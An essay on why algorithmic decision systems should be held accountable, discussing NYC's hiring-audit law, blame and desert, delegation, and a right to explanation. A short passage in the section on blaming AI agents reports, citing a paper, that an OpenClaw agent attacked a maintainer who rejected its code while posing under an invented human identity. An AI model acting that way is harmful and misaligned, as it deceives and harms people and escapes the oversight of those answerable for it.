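In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the effect on people working with computers. They studied automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or wait for its prompt, when other information shows that something is wrong. Volunteers carried out simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that was not always reliable. Those who had to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer such errors than those who were not held accountable. This is encouraging for the benefits office, where caseworkers are supposed to catch the model's mistakes. But the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last through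 months of routine work with a computer that was nearly always right.

The best-documented attempt to require audits by law is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023. It covers software that employers use to choose among candidates for jobs and promotions. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), employers may not use such a tool unless it has undergone a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

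The central measure in these audits is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that score candidates, the city's rules instead compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023) argues that this method cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are spread on either side of the median. If 100 men and 100 women applied for a job and 50 of each scored above the median, the audit would show no disparity, even if the 20 highest scorers were all men and the employer interviewed only those 20.

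According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the rules also do not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process, or what evidence the auditor should collect. An employer could therefore publish a reassuring audit of a tool whose results its recruiters routinely override.

Groves and colleagues found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites this figure and notes that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later searched for all public audits up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. It is hard to judge whether that number is low, since nobody knows how many employers use such tools. Gerchick and colleagues also note that even some of the auditors have argued that these audits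 fall short of a full evaluation of a hiring tool.

Official findings suggest that many employers were not complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. Auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the agency had found only one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints. A summary of the audit on the blog 100percentbronx (2025) adds that the agency had particular trouble with employers who neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit of it. Job applicants were often unaware that software was screening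 them, so they did not know to complain.

Weak detection of this kind undermines deterrence. Suppose the council makes its benefits office pay £1,500 for every wrongful refusal, but only a quarter of the victims come forward. The office would expect to pay £75,000 a year, and halving its errors would save it £37,500. It would have no financial reason to spend £100,000 on halving them, although applicants would gain £150,000 if it did.

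The Comptroller's audit was itself an exercise in accountability, with the agency as the actor, and it exposed failures. The agency has committed to adopting most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. There are also signs of broader change at the agency. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement under the agency's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. It is uncertain whether this will extend to hiring software, and an earlier audit gives some reason for doubt. In 2023 the Comptroller made recommendations about the city government's own use of AI, and three years later the city had only partially carried them out, according to McDonough (2026) in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's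 AI governance*.

These findings show whether employers and agencies met their obligations, but not whether discrimination in hiring fell, which is what someone trying to minimise harm most needs to know. The laboratory experiments measure errors directly, but in artificial conditions. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it plausible that well-designed accountability reduces harm, and quite likely that a badly enforced duty to publish an audit does little. They do not support any particular value of r, and the one half used in the calculation is only an assumption.

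### Contingency and substitutes

Steets objects that any justification from good effects is contingent. If accountability is valuable only for its effects, the case for it depends on the evidence for those effects. She compares this to defending democracy. A democrat could dispute claims that authoritarian governments are more efficient, but Steets thinks it more effective to argue that democracy has value in itself because it is based on the rights of individuals.

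For many purposes this is not a defect. Fire inspections are justified only because buildings catch fire, and that is no objection to them. It seems right that a council should inspect a dangerous system more closely than a safe one. The inequality above also partly answers Steets's complaint that such arguments leave open which kind of account is owed, since the council can compare an audit with an appeal by estimating what each would save and cost. But it would have to make new estimates for every system, often with very poor data.

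The harm argument's dependence on the error rate matters more to those who think applicants have a right to an account. It would be strange for a right to disappear whenever the error rate fell below 1.33%, particularly as applicants would have no way of knowing when that had happened. The argument can explain why giving them an account would be prudent, but not why they would be entitled to one.

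A related objection to the fourth step of the argument, which Steets raises, is that if accountability is a means to something else, an institution can always choose another instrument that seems likely to produce the same result. Suppose the office could buy a second program that rechecked every refusal and caught half of the wrongful ones for £20,000 a year. At an error rate of 2%, it would save applicants as much as the audit for a fifth of the price. Only 100 wrongful refusals would then remain, and an audit that halved those would save £75,000, which is less than its cost. The council would have good reason to drop the audit, even though nobody at the office would have explained its decisions to anyone.

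One reply is that most substitutes for accountability depend on it to work. Somebody has to check that the second program catches half of the errors, and the office and the supplier would both prefer to hear that it does. An organisation that checks itself may also choose not to look very hard, for the reasons that *A relationship and not a thing* gives. This is a good argument for having someone outside the office test its safeguards, but it supports much less accountability than most campaigners want, because an outside engineer could test both programs without hearing from any applicants.

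Another reply is that checking cannot compensate people who have already lost money. But the council could also provide compensation without accountability. It could set up a fund that paid £1,500 to anyone who was wrongly refused, without a hearing or any inquiry into the cause. The applicants would recover their losses without anyone at the office having to answer for the refusals.

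## Desert and blame

An applicant who got her £1,500 from such a fund might still be angry if she learned that the manager of the benefits office knew the model misread part-time wages, and switched it on anyway because he had promised the council a launch date. She may think he should have to answer for what he did. Her reason is that people who do wrong deserve to answer for it, which is the oldest justification for accountability that does not rest on preventing harm.

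The argument has four premises:

1. People who culpably do wrong deserve blame and, if the wrong is serious, a penalty.
2. The fact that they deserve it is a reason to impose it, even if nothing good comes of doing so.
3. Nobody can fairly blame or penalise them without first hearing and judging their explanation.
4. Some of the people who build or use algorithmic systems culpably do wrong.

People act culpably, roughly, when they intend the wrong or are reckless or grossly negligent about it. If the premises are true, there is a reason to make such people explain themselves to a forum, whatever the effects. The manager would have to appear before the council even if he were about to retire, the office had scrapped the model and nobody could learn anything from the case. Someone who cared only about preventing harm would see no point in the hearing.

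### Blame as a way of treating people

*Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1962) uses everyday feelings to explain the claim that desert is a reason even when nothing good follows, which can sound like a demand for revenge. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt far more. We demand some goodwill from one another and resent people who ignore that demand. Indignation is the same reaction on behalf of someone else, and guilt is what wrongdoers feel when they accept that the demand was fair.

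Strawson contrasts these reactions with the "objective attitude", in which we see a person as something to manage, treat or train. We take this attitude towards people with severe delusions, and can take it towards anyone for a while. But we cannot quarrel or reason with someone we see only in this way. If the council only worked out which incentive would make the manager more careful next time, it would be treating him like a faulty component. If it blames him, it treats him as someone who understood what he owed the applicants and could have acted on it. He can answer by showing that nobody had told him about the fault, which would remove the ground for resentment without suggesting that he was not a responsible adult. Strawson concludes that the usefulness of blame in regulating behaviour is the wrong sort of basis for it.

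Later philosophers gave "accountability" a technical meaning along these lines. In a 1996 essay, Gary Watson distinguished two senses of responsibility. Conduct is attributable to a person if it expresses what she values. She is accountable for it if others may make demands of her and may blame or sanction her for failing to meet them. Since blame and sanctions are burdens, Watson thought fairness required a reasonable opportunity to avoid them. David Shoemaker added a third kind of responsibility, answerability, which applies when we can properly ask people for their reasons. He too reserved "accountability" for liability to blame or similar responses.

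Bovens's definition is closer to Shoemaker's answerability, with a forum and possible consequences added. The club treasurer with spotless books is accountable to the members in Bovens's sense, but she has done nothing they could blame her for. The manager is open to blame even if no forum exists to hear him.

Strawson explains why people blame one another, but a council deciding whether to set up a tribunal needs a further argument. He holds that resentment and similar attitudes, taken as a whole, come with human society and neither need nor allow outside justification. This is plausible for resentment, which nobody chose to have, but a council can choose not to have a tribunal. Strawson himself did not think people should accept punishments they knew to be wholly useless. McGeer (2014) goes further and reads him as a consequentialist who justifies the practice of holding people responsible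 partly by its results.

A milder version of the argument drops the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. Kelly (2023), in *Accountability in Criminal Justice*, describes Stephen Darwall's view that an injured person has the standing to demand that the wrongdoer answer to her, even if no further good comes of it. On this view, the manager deserves to face the applicant's questions. This suits accountability better than retribution does, because he owes her the answer itself, whereas retribution treats the answer only as a step towards a penalty.

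Kelly rejects desert as a basis for criminal justice. She argues that people do not deserve the upbringing and abilities that shape their choices, and that courts struggle to tell whether someone could not resist an impulse or simply did not. She also thinks that believing in deserved punishment reduces sympathy for offenders and makes extreme sentences seem normal. Caseworkers have less to fear than criminal defendants, but they need some of the same protection. For example, a caseworker who approved the model's refusals without reading the files looks careless to anyone who does not know that she had two minutes for each file.

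### Why sanction only wrongdoers?

Someone who justifies accountability by its effects has to explain why only wrongdoers should face sanctions. If penalties exist to deter, the council might as well make an example of an innocent engineer after a scandal. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, answers by distinguishing between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it. In his example, a boy asks his father why J is in jail, and the father replies that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father talks about protecting good people from bad ones. The first question is for a judge, who considers what J did, and the second is for a legislator, who considers what the law will achieve.

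Rawls tests this with an imaginary practice called "telishment", under which officials may frame an innocent person whenever they think society would benefit. Nobody would know whether a convicted person had done anything wrong, or who would be next. Rawls compares punishment to a price system, which can guide behaviour only if the price depends on what people do. Suppose the council fines engineers £10,000 for knowingly releasing a faulty model, and catches 30% of those who do it. An engineer who breaks the rule loses £3,000 on average, and can avoid this by obeying. If the council also fined 30% of innocent engineers, obeying would save them nothing. A defender of harm minimisation can therefore reserve sanctions for wrongdoers without believing that anyone deserves to suffer.

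The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a similar distinction in 1959 between the general justifying aim of punishment and its distribution, meaning whom the state may punish and how severely. As Gardner (2008) explains in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, Hart thought the aim was to reduce future wrongdoing and that even a guilty person's suffering always counted against punishment. But he did not think this aim could explain the distribution. According to course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 34*, his reason was that punishing people who had a good excuse might still deter others, who would take more care if they knew that no excuse would save them. Hart instead argued, according to the same notes, that people with a good excuse should be spared because society may fairly enforce its laws only if people have an opportunity to avoid punishment.

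Hart accepted that officials might sometimes be right to punish an innocent person, but thought they would then be sacrificing something other than welfare. He objected that Rawls's approach left them nothing to regret, since they would merely be exchanging a smaller amount of welfare for a larger one. Gardner replies that a rule is itself a reason to act, so breaking it can be regrettable even if welfare is the only thing of value.

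Degrees of blame are harder for harm minimisation to explain. Feinberg, in *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, discusses the objection that if the law aims only to prevent harm, judges should punish one thief more than another only for stealing more. In practice they also consider how blameworthy each thief was. Most people would similarly want a caseworker who refused one applicant out of spite to be treated more harshly than an engineer whose honest mistake caused 200 refusals. A harm minimiser can reply that threats of punishment prevent spite more effectively than they prevent honest mistakes. This may justify much of the difference in treatment, but people angry with the caseworker are seldom thinking about deterrence.

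Rawls and Hart thus show how someone can justify the practice of imposing sanctions by its effects and still treat guilt as a limit on them. Their distinctions give no reason to question the retiring manager when no good will follow, and a believer in desert and a harm minimiser still disagree about that case.

### The retribution gap

With algorithms, the premise that somebody has culpably done wrong is often in doubt. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that as machines act with less human control, they will injure people in cases where nobody deserves blame, but people will still look for a culprit. He cites research by Carlsmith and Darley, which found that people tend to match punishment to blameworthiness, even when they claim to favour deterrence.

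Danaher argues that the machine lacks the mental capacities that blame requires. Its makers may not have been reckless or grossly negligent, because a learning system can behave in ways they could not have expected. And when a large team builds a system, each member may deserve only a small share of blame, far less than the injury seems to warrant. Strict liability or an insurance fund could compensate the victim, but neither would make anyone deserve punishment.

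Suppose the benefits office's model has learned to refuse people who have moved house twice in a year, and a woman it refuses loses her home. The engineers ran every standard test, the manager took their advice and the caseworker saw nothing unusual. Each of them could perhaps have been slightly more careful, but nobody did anything as bad as what happened to her.

Danaher concedes that a strict retributivist, who believes in punishing people because and only because they deserve it, should see no gap here if nobody deserves punishment. The mismatch between the punishment people want and what anyone deserves worries him because people may pick a scapegoat or lose respect for a legal system that finds no one guilty. He adds that it may also make people more willing to listen to opponents of retribution.

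Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that we should distrust the wish for retribution. Drawing on work by Wiegman, he argues that anger at wrongdoers evolved because punishing them had useful consequences, so the feeling that punishment is right regardless of its consequences is poor evidence that it is. He also describes how, after a self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, although the vans belonged to another company, Waymo. Their motives are uncertain, but the attacks look like the scapegoating that Danaher feared. Kraaijeveld thinks that people can train themselves not to act on such impulses when there is no culprit.

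This weakens any argument that relies on the intuition alone. It is less of a problem for Darwall's view, which appeals to the equal standing of the victim and the wrongdoer. Kraaijeveld also accepts that retribution might have some other justification.

The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Kraaijeveld mentions Sven Nyholm's suggestion that we should understand what robots do as collaboration with people rather than purely independent action. This is persuasive for the benefits office, where people chose the model, kept it running and could have switched it off. But people can be in charge without being culpable, so Nyholm's point does not show that anyone deserves much blame.

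Danaher considers a rule that would make senior managers answer for their machines as military commanders answer for their troops. The managers would at least know the terms in advance, but such a rule can punish people who have done little wrong. After the Second World War, the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes that his troops had committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

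An organisation may be a better target for blame than its managers. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can bear responsibility in its own right if it can make judgements about its choices and control what it does. A benefits office can be at fault for having poor testing procedures even if every employee followed them conscientiously. Danaher doubts that this would satisfy people, since after the 2008 financial crisis many wanted individual bankers punished, not just their banks fined. However, his own concession to the retributivist applies here too, because what would satisfy people does not settle who deserves what. A more serious difficulty is that a fine on a public office would fall on taxpayers, who did nothing wrong. The office could instead admit its fault and explain it in public.

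Kelly also observes that someone can wrong a victim without being fully to blame. The woman who lost her home might then be entitled to an answer even if nobody deserved much punishment. Her claim would rest on what the office owed her rather than on what anyone there deserved.

### Blaming an AI agent

Danaher wrote before language models could discuss moral reasons at length, so his doubts about machines should be reconsidered. *No One to Blame* compares being accountable to being a company director. Expertise alone does not make someone a director, because an institution has to give the role to someone it expects to be able to perform it. According to the paper, AI systems cannot perform the role of an accountable party because they cannot feel remorse, so some arrangements leave nobody who can fill it.

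The paper lists 20 conditions of this kind, drawn from published research and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and reports that 17 of them are present in OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of a software project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified.

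The paper argues that no effort can achieve accountability while such an arrangement persists, but people can change it. If agents had to carry a record of who ran them, the maintainer would have somebody to question. Whether the operator deserved blame would depend on her instructions and what she could have foreseen. The paper also cites research suggesting that some organisations benefit from the lack of accountability and present AI as independent of human influence to avoid consequences. People who deliberately ensure that nobody can answer for a system are good candidates for blame themselves.

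*Designing for Accountable Agents* is more hopeful about the agents, mainly because it is less concerned with blame. A software agent could plausibly give an account of its conduct and answer questions about it. It could also respond to the threat of a sanction by prioritising the goals it must answer for. But this would show only that sanctions could control the agent, not that it deserved them. Control is the kind of reason for sanctions that belongs to Strawson's objective attitude.

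### Wrongdoing without harm

In the harmless case, nobody has done anything blameworthy, so desert is no reason for the benefits office to account for itself. If the office owed applicants an explanation on some other ground, refusing to give one would be wrong and desert could justify a penalty for the refusal, but desert cannot create the duty to explain.

The result changes if there is a wrong but no harm. Suppose the manager switches on the model knowing that it misreads part-time wages, but by luck no part-time worker applies before a routine update corrects the fault. A harm minimiser might investigate to stop him taking the same risk again, but would have little reason to do so once he had retired. Desert is still a reason to question him, because he was willing to risk other people's income. The same is true of the employer whose algorithm discriminated against a woman who then found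 a job she preferred. Strawson allows for such cases when he notes that the injury in an insult, or in studied indifference, lies mainly or entirely in the attitude shown.

Desert therefore supports inquiries and disciplinary hearings when somebody may have done wrong, with penalties proportionate to the fault. It also gives the office a reason to keep records, since a tribunal would need to establish what the manager knew when he switched the model on. It is a weak reason for auditing 10,000 decisions a year at an office that nobody suspects. A retributivist who thinks it good in itself that the guilty suffer could favour audits as a way of finding them, but the value of an audit would then depend on how many culprits it was likely to find, and many of a model's errors are nobody's fault.

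Desert also does not support an impact assessment before launch, when nobody has yet misused the system, or an appeal against an innocent mistake. If the office refuses a woman in error, she needs it to reverse the decision, whether or not anyone deserves blame. Strict liability is compatible with desert when it is used to compensate her, but not when it is used to punish an engineer who took all reasonable care.

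## Delegation: accounts owed by those who act for others

An engineer who took all reasonable care deserves no punishment, but her employer may still ask what she has been working on, even if it doesn't suspect her of anything. She is doing the firm's work with the firm's money, so she owes it an answer. Some writers think that accountability in general rests on relationships like this one, in which one party acts for another.

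### The trusted agent

Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, distinguishes two senses of the word. Forensic accountability is liability to judgement by a tribunal that applies an established standard, as when a court tries a deposed tyrant. Agent accountability is the duty of someone who acts for another person (the agent) to tell that person (the principal) what he has been doing. "Agent" here does not refer to AI. An estate agent, for example, has this duty to a client for whom he arranges the purchase of a house.

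An estate agent answers to his client, whereas a defendant in court answers to the law, since he works for neither the judge nor the prosecutor. The court has to judge the defendant by the existing standard, but a client can use her own. She may drop an agent who broke no rule and got her a fair price, simply because she disliked how he treated the sellers.

Suppose a woman who lives abroad pays a manager to let her flat. For ten years he has found good tenants, charged the going rent and passed on every pound, and she rightly trusts him completely. When she asks who lives there and what he spent on repairs, he replies that she has had her money and need not know the rest. On Waldron's view, he owes her an answer because he is using her property and acting in her name, and she may have to take responsibility for what he does. He owes it even though she suspects nothing and has no thought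 of dismissing him.

The manager also has to make his account intelligible. He cannot hand the principal a box of receipts and leave her to work out what happened. Waldron regards this explaining as part of accountability, whatever the principal does with the information. The manager owes her an explanation even if she gave him no instructions. If she left everything to his judgement, he has more to explain, because he made more decisions on her behalf.

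This extends to government only if public business belongs to the public. In a kingdom that the king owned, the sheriffs would answer to him, and he might have duties towards his subjects without being their agent. Waldron argues that in a democracy officials act for the people and owe them an account of their conduct, even when it is wise. Similarly, officials chosen by lot in ancient Athens had to submit to a scrutiny and audit when they left office, whether or not anyone had complained.

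### The flawless office

This argument still applies when the model does no harm, because it does not depend on errors. The benefits office spends public money and decides in the public's name, even if its model is perfect and everybody knows it. Citizens would know that every decision followed the benefit rules, but not what the office paid for the model, which of their records it uses, or why the manager chose it over hiring more caseworkers. As principals, they can judge the office by their own criteria, so they might object to a program that searches people's bank statements even if it never misreads one. Without an account of these choices, they could not direct a service that belongs to them.

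Thomas Hobbes argued that a multitude can act as one body only through its ruler, so it cannot hold that ruler to account. Waldron replies that once a government has united people, they can organise without it. He adds that officials owe accounts to individuals and groups as well as to the people as a whole, so no official may tell a citizen that the government's conduct is none of her business. Edward Rubin, who reviewed Waldron's paper for Jotwell, thinks this counts against a 1974 decision in which the United States Supreme Court let the CIA keep its budget secret, although the Constitution requires regular published accounts of public money.

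An applicant has this claim mainly as a citizen, and a taxpayer who has never applied for anything could ask the same questions about the model. Each applicant may also have a claim about her own rights, since Waldron accepts that a government is in a sense accountable to each person for protecting that person's rights. But the argument most clearly supports a plain-language public account of the model and a chance for citizens and councillors to question it. That would cost far less than 10,000 individual explanations.

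Delegation also helps to settle who should answer the questions. Lindberg (2009) argues in *Accountability* that only someone with discretion can be accountable, which excludes a person who merely carries out another's will. If the office requires its caseworkers to follow the model, citizens should put their questions to the manager who chose the model. The software firm acts for the office, so it owes its account to the office. The manager could not use the firm's secrecy about its methods as an excuse, because officials in the middle of such a chain have a duty to the public to question their own agents.

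A model may be too complex for anyone to explain fully. The duty to make an account intelligible extends only as far as humanly possible, but the manager could still say how the office tested the model and why he preferred it to a simpler one. Citizens might decide they prefer accuracy to a full explanation. Secrecy is harder to justify than complexity. Waldron allows it only in very specific areas, which might include the exact signs a program uses to detect fraud.

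He also warns against presenting customer feedback as accountability. An office that asked applicants to rate its website could ignore the ratings, and it would not have explained anything.

### From delegation to accountability

Steets wants a justification that covers companies, charities and international partnerships as well as governments. Her argument has three steps:

1. Whoever acts on another's behalf has a duty to act in that person's best interest.
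2. In an institution, only appropriate accountability mechanisms can secure this and respect the principal's autonomy.
3. The same holds when nobody formally handed over the authority.

The first step draws on the duty to keep promises and contracts. Since no contract can list all of a client's interests, Steets also appeals to the law on fiduciaries such as lawyers, guardians and company directors, whose duty of loyalty forbids conflicts of interest and profiting from their position. John Locke held governments to a similar duty because, he argued, rational people would set up a government only to protect their liberty and property.

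There are two reasons for the second step. The first is that agents are fallible and may abuse their authority. The second is that people form their own ideas of what is good for them, so even a well-meaning agent has to find out what they want. Accountability lets people tell the agent what they want when they set the task, during the work, and afterwards. A benefits manager might believe that the public wants fast decisions, then learn at a council hearing that most people would happily wait another week to speak to a caseworker.

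The third step begins with everyday cases. When a passenger hands a suitcase to a bus driver, the bus company becomes responsible for it, even though the passenger signs nothing. Authorisation can also come later, as when companies adopt reporting guidelines that they never asked anyone to write. Sometimes it can only be hypothetical. A charity that acts for small children has to ask what they would agree to if they could consider the matter. German law similarly requires anyone who manages another person's affairs without permission to follow that person's actual or presumed wishes.

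The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Steets replies that this is a problem only if the contract is meant to bind people who never agreed to it. Hers binds the agent, who has taken on the authority. Her reply is persuasive for a guardian or a government, but she concedes that where people are free to reject what a self-appointed organisation does, accountability to them is a matter of effectiveness rather than right.

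### Power over others

Many campaigners rely on a simpler principle, that organisations should answer to anyone over whom they have power. *Democratic Accountability of Non-Governmental Organizations* (2002) holds that how strong an organisation's accountability needs to be depends on its power. Steets finds this appealing but asks what justifies it. She accepts that managers have moral duties to the people they influence, but denies that every moral duty needs an institution to enforce it. Such complete control, she argues, would leave nobody free to do right by choice, and the Kantian version of the argument is meant to respect that freedom.

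Power also doesn't explain why different groups are entitled to different things. German employees have seats on company boards, local communities decide on planning permission, and customers get a list of ingredients. Steets thinks delegation explains this, because each group has given the company a different kind of authority. She therefore argues that an organisation's function determines what form its accountability should take. Someone who manages property should report the returns, and an office that applies rules should show that it applies them impartially.

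Being affected by a decision is an even weaker basis for a claim. Steets quotes the political scientist Robert Keohane, who argued in 2002 that if being affected were enough, almost nothing could be done, because too many people could demand consultation or a veto. When a lender approves one couple's mortgage, another couple may lose the house they hoped to buy. The second couple is badly affected, but it would be odd if the lender had to explain its model to them.

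However, Keohane (2006), in *Accountability in World Politics*, has more doubts about delegation than this suggests. He distinguishes internal accountability, to those who gave an organisation its power, from external accountability, to those whom its actions affect. The World Bank answers to the governments that fund it, and perhaps it should also answer to poor farmers in the countries where it works. He says external accountability matters most morally. This is consistent with his earlier remark, since being affected could be part of a valid claim without being sufficient for one. But relying on delegation alone has a weakness, because a bank could satisfy every government that funds it and still ignore the farmers.

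The all-affected principle could cover the farmers without covering everyone if it applied only to institutions that govern. Macdonald defends roughly this version in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, as a way of distributing political power within such institutions. Another option is to treat the farmers as hypothetical principals. Steets already counts local communities among a company's principals, because they authorise it to operate on their territory. But a community that tolerates a factory may not have authorised anything. Her distinction between principals and bystanders therefore depends on a prior judgement about whose permission an organisation needs.

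### The private lender

A private lender with a flawless model acts for its investors and owes them an account of how it does so. The applicants it refuses are on the other side of the transaction, like the seller of a house, who cannot demand to know how the buyer's agent settled on an offer. The lender does not act for these applicants, and they gave it no authority over their affairs, so delegation gives them no claim to an explanation of the refusal.

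Loan applicants do entrust their bank statements to the lender, so it may have to tell them who saw the statements and whether it passed them on. That would still not tell an applicant why the model gave her a low score.

Legislators could try to close the gap by making lenders fiduciaries of their applicants. This works for a broker whom a borrower pays to search the market, because he acts for her and should be able to explain why his software ranked one loan above another. It does not work for a lender, because fiduciaries may not take on conflicting duties, and a loan can be good for the applicant but bad for the lender's investors. The philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster raised a similar objection to Freeman's proposal that managers should be fiduciaries for all stakeholders, warning that divided loyalties would push a company towards paralysis. A law could impose a narrower duty, such as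 honesty about the reasons for a refusal, but that duty would not arise from acting for the applicant.

Public licences look more promising, since Steets counts governments that authorise a company's operations among the company's principals. If lenders needed a licence, a regulator could question them about their models on the public's behalf. But a licence usually permits a business to pursue its own ends, just as a driving licence lets a motorist go where she likes. The lender would answer for keeping to the licence's conditions, which is forensic accountability. Parliament could require lenders to explain every refusal as a condition of the licence, but it would need a reason other than delegation. If a city pays the lender to distribute publicly funded loans for home repairs, however, the lender is doing the city's business and owes the same kind of account as the benefits office.

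### Is this harm prevention after all?

A harm minimiser may suspect that the agent's duty exists only to protect the principal from loss, and much of the literature encourages this suspicion. Steets says that accountability prevents the abuse of authority, and Keohane gives essentially the same reason. *The Purpose and Limits of Electoral Accountability* argues that the purpose of holding governments to account at elections is to stop rulers from doing or allowing substantial harm, and that voters need not assess everything a government does. Economists reach a similar conclusion about firms, because managers tend to be less careful with other people's money than with their own. These economists recommend the arrangement with the lowest combined cost of supervision and remaining losses, so a landlord with a perfect manager should not pay for any supervision.

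Part of the delegation argument still applies in the harmless case. The concern about abuse does not, but the point about preferences partly does, because an office whose model applies the rules perfectly may still not know whether citizens want to keep those rules, or want a machine to apply them. If everyone were known to be content, the only remaining argument would be Waldron's claim that the principal is entitled to know about her own business.

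A harm minimiser can again attribute the intuition behind that claim to habit, since property owners are generally safer when every manager must produce accounts. The law offers some support for this explanation. Fiduciaries may not profit from their position even when the client loses nothing, and Steets quotes the legal scholar Ernest Weinrib, who justifies this strictness by the need to control fiduciaries' discretion.

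The rule seems to have another purpose as well, because the owner of the flat could reasonably ask for an account even if she knew that her manager was honest. She wants to know who lives in her flat, and he is deciding for her which facts about it she may have. Like the homeowner whose bed a stranger borrowed, she has lost only her say over what is hers. One could call that loss of control a harm, but it is not an ordinary loss of money or health, and a calculation of what an audit saves would not include it. The duty that remains is fairly light, since a short, honest statement would fulfil it. The case for expensive audits still depends mostly on what might go wrong.

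### Government as a trust

The political theorist Mark Philp agrees that accountability does not require sanctions, but prefers to compare government to a trust. The comparison goes back at least to Cicero, according to Criddle, Fox-Decent and colleagues in *Fiduciary Government*. In a trust, a settlor gives property to a trustee, who manages it for a beneficiary on the settlor's terms. According to Waldron, citing Philp's *Political Conduct* (2007), Philp's reason seems to be that the people government is supposed to benefit do not always have the power to hold it to account. In *Delimiting Democratic Accountability* (2009), Philp also warns that people tend to inflate the concept of accountability, and that some combinations of democracy and accountability can seriously damage politics.

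Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, give further reasons to see officials as trustees. Officials make decisions that bind the public, whereas employees do not make rules for their employers. The public often chooses officials for their judgement, and a judge may have a duty to resist the wishes of those who appointed her. A trustee can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within her powers and served the purpose of her office. If citizens disliked the benefits model, an agent in the strict sense would have to give it up, but the manager, as a trustee, could reply that it was lawful and got money to the people the scheme was meant for.

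Waldron thinks an agent can have discretion. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a member of parliament should not take their instructions. But three years later he sent them a long explanation of his conduct over America, and he accepted their verdict when they voted him out in 1780. Waldron mainly objects that trusts make the public passive. He says beneficiaries have to go through a court and can hold the trustee only to the original terms. He may overstate the contrast between trustees and agents, since trustees in common-law countries normally have to keep accounts and show them to beneficiaries. Steets notes that being accountable originally meant answering for money held in trust.

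The trust model therefore also requires an account when no one is harmed, but a narrower one. The benefits office would have to show that it kept to the purposes of the scheme, but could decline to discuss whether citizens would have preferred another model. The trust model does, however, cover people whom agency leaves out. A foreign resident who is entitled to housing benefit but cannot vote is hardly one of the office's principals, yet the scheme exists partly for her, so she can ask whether the office has kept to its terms. The applicant whom the private lender refused cannot ask that of the lender, because nobody set it up for her benefit.

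## Respect for the person affected by a decision

The applicant refused by the private lender may still think the lender owes her a reason. It has gone through her bank statements and judged her a poor risk, and she may feel that nobody should judge a person this way and then decline to say why. On this view, anyone who makes an important decision about her, whether or not they act on her behalf, owes her reasons because she can understand them and argue with them.

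### The dignitary tradition

American lawyers have debated this idea in connection with due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), officials had stopped a man's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed this after weighing what he stood to lose, how far a hearing would reduce the risk of error, and what hearings would cost the government. This test resembles the calculation of whether an audit is worth its cost, and under it a hearing that could not correct any mistakes would have no value.

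The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the Court's approach and developed a "dignitary" alternative in *Due Process in the Administrative State* (1985). Judges who followed it would consider how a procedure affects the people who go through it, as well as how often it produces the right answer. Officials can slight people by keeping the rules secret or by shutting them out of discussion of their own case. Mashaw conceded that people might be deluded in feeling that procedure matters whatever the result, since those who want a better result often complain about the procedure instead. But he thought people do distinguish between losing and being treated unfairly.

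On Stephen Darwall's view of blame, victims have the standing to demand an answer. His book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) gives a more general account of such claims. Suppose a man is standing on a woman's foot. A bystander could point out that pain is bad and that the man could stop some of it by moving. That gives him a reason to move, but he could weigh it against pain elsewhere. If the woman tells him to get off, she makes a claim on him, and he has to recognise her authority to make it if he regards her as an equal. Darwall thinks that respecting people as persons involves recognising this authority.

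However, the woman already had a right not to have her foot stepped on, and Darwall's account does not by itself show that people have a similar right to explanations. Often they have no such right. Someone who turns down a marriage proposal or starts buying bread from another baker may keep the reasons private without showing contempt for anyone. A defender of the dignitary view has to explain why the benefits office and the lender are different.

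### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, finds the difference in the kind of institution that makes the decision. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she understands rights as limits on decision-makers' discretion that protect people from unacceptable results. Her argument has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within hierarchical institutions that they cannot avoid.
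2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten this interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. The cost of explanations is one that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear.

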